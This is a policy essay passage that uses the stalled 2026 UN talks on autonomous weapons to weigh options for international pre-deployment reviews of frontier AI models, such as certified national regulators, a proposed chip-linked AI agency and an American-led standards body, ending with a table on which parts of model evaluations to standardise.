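*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. Supporters first stopped insisting on a protocol, a binding addition to the convention, and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

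The parties gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to write the text, and will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

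The two-year mandate at least requires drafting. But the campaign group's remedy was meant to take the decision away from interested states, and at the conference the consensus rule gave two of the most powerful ones a veto over that decision. Consensus does not always prevent binding rules, since parties to the same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995. But after more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons, they have not yet agreed even to negotiate a treaty.

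Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, without Russia and the United States. It would bind only the countries that joined, as the Convention on Cluster Munitions does, but it would give their reviewers a common rule. Even national reviews were contentious in the talks. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers complained in January that the draft text recommended legal reviews and testing instead of requiring them.

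### How far the argument applies to AI models

The group's objection also applies quite well to pre-deployment reviews of AI models. The government with the best access to a model is often the one whose economy and intelligence agencies benefit most from it. For example, other countries have no say in the American classified programme.

The worry about precedents also applies here, because an institute that judges each model mainly against the last one it cleared could approve a long series of small increases in a dangerous ability. The institute could prevent this by setting a limit in advance, provided officials did not raise it each time a model came close.

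But countries have more control over AI products than over foreign weapons. The EU can order a model off its market, but it cannot stop another country's army from buying a drone. Outsiders can also test a model once its weights are public. These powers protect a country from harmful products at home but do little against an attacker who uses a model from abroad. International limits are therefore most useful for dangers that cross borders, such as hacking and biological weapons, and least useful for issues such as privacy or offensive content.

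### Certified regulators or a single body

Several proposals would go beyond aligning national AI reviews. Some would have an international organisation check national regulators, which would continue to review the AI models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an organisation that would set safety standards, help governments meet them and perhaps monitor whether they do. It would be based on bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the international organisations for civil aviation and shipping. Domestic regulators would have less work identifying the rules they need.

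Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would have a stronger means of enforcement, because only countries with a certified regime could import advanced chips. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the Network in stages, first running evaluations, then developing safeguards and monitoring compliance, and later trying out inspections of data centres. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give countries without large developers a reason to join.

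The plan depends on a small number of companies controlling the supply of chips. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if developers could build the most advanced models with less computing power or spread the training over many sites. A country that made its own advanced chips would have less to lose by staying out of the plan.

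*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes a new intergovernmental organisation that would begin as a forum for debate and gain regulatory powers as support grew. It argues that one country's AI policy affects others, so the regulator should eventually be able to make binding rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions. This proposal comes closest to the campaign group's view that interested states should not decide alone. However, the governments could not agree on the word "negotiate", and this proposal would require the most of them.

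According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of the largest American developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all want outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Hassabis calls it a Frontier AI Standards Body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. SiliconANGLE reports that once the body's assessment had proved effective, developers would be able to deploy a model in the American market only if it passed.

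Such a body could start sooner than a treaty organisation, and access to the American market is a powerful incentive. But it would replace several interested governments with one, at the suggestion of the companies it would test. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* expresses doubt that China would follow an American standards body. Hassabis presents the body as a starting point for shared international standards. Other governments would probably find that more convincing if they had votes in the body and access to its evidence from the beginning.

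With any single testing body, countries would also lose the benefit of a second review. If it missed 30% of dangers, every country that relied on it would miss the same 30%. Certifying national regulators avoids this, provided the certificate requires a minimum standard and leaves them free to use different tests. A common limit also allows different tests. Governments could agree that no developer may release a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and still let several institutes test for that ability in different ways.

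### Which parts to make alike

| Part of the review | Better alike or varied | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Alike | Readers can see what each institute did and why results differ |
| Scoring of clear outcomes | Alike | Giving the same answer different marks teaches nobody anything about the model |
| Elicitation | Common minimum, varied beyond it | Rules out rushed work without capping the effort |
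| Task design | Small common core, the rest varied | Separate tasks cover more dangers, and a leak spoils fewer of them |
| Attack methods | Varied | A safeguard may resist one method and fail against another |
| Limits for release | Common for severe dangers that cross borders | Other countries share the harm |

Variety is most useful in attack methods, because a successful attack is informative even if it can't be compared with other results. If a Korean team gets past a safeguard that a British team could not, the developer has to repair the safeguard, and nobody needs to reconcile the two results. If both teams had used the same methods, both might have reported that the safeguard held.

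Common rules make sense for scoring, because a score is useful only when compared with a limit or another model's score. Local rules still make sense for tests in which people judge whether a response is harmful.

Two institutes with ten days each to review a system could both spend two days on the same core tasks, with the same settings and scoring. If their scores differed by more than chance would explain, they would know that something had gone wrong in the testing. Each could spend the other eight days on its own tasks and attacks, and both could report everything in the same form. A difference in this second part would usually mean that one institute had found something the other had not looked for.

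Governments would still need a rule for when only one institute finds a danger. They could agree that if any member issues a documented warning, the others must examine the evidence before the developer releases the model in their countries. Each government would still decide for itself, and a short deadline would limit the delay from false alarms. This rule would be much weaker than the treaty that campaigners want for autonomous weapons. Governments that cannot compel a developer to wait would need new powers or the developer's consent.
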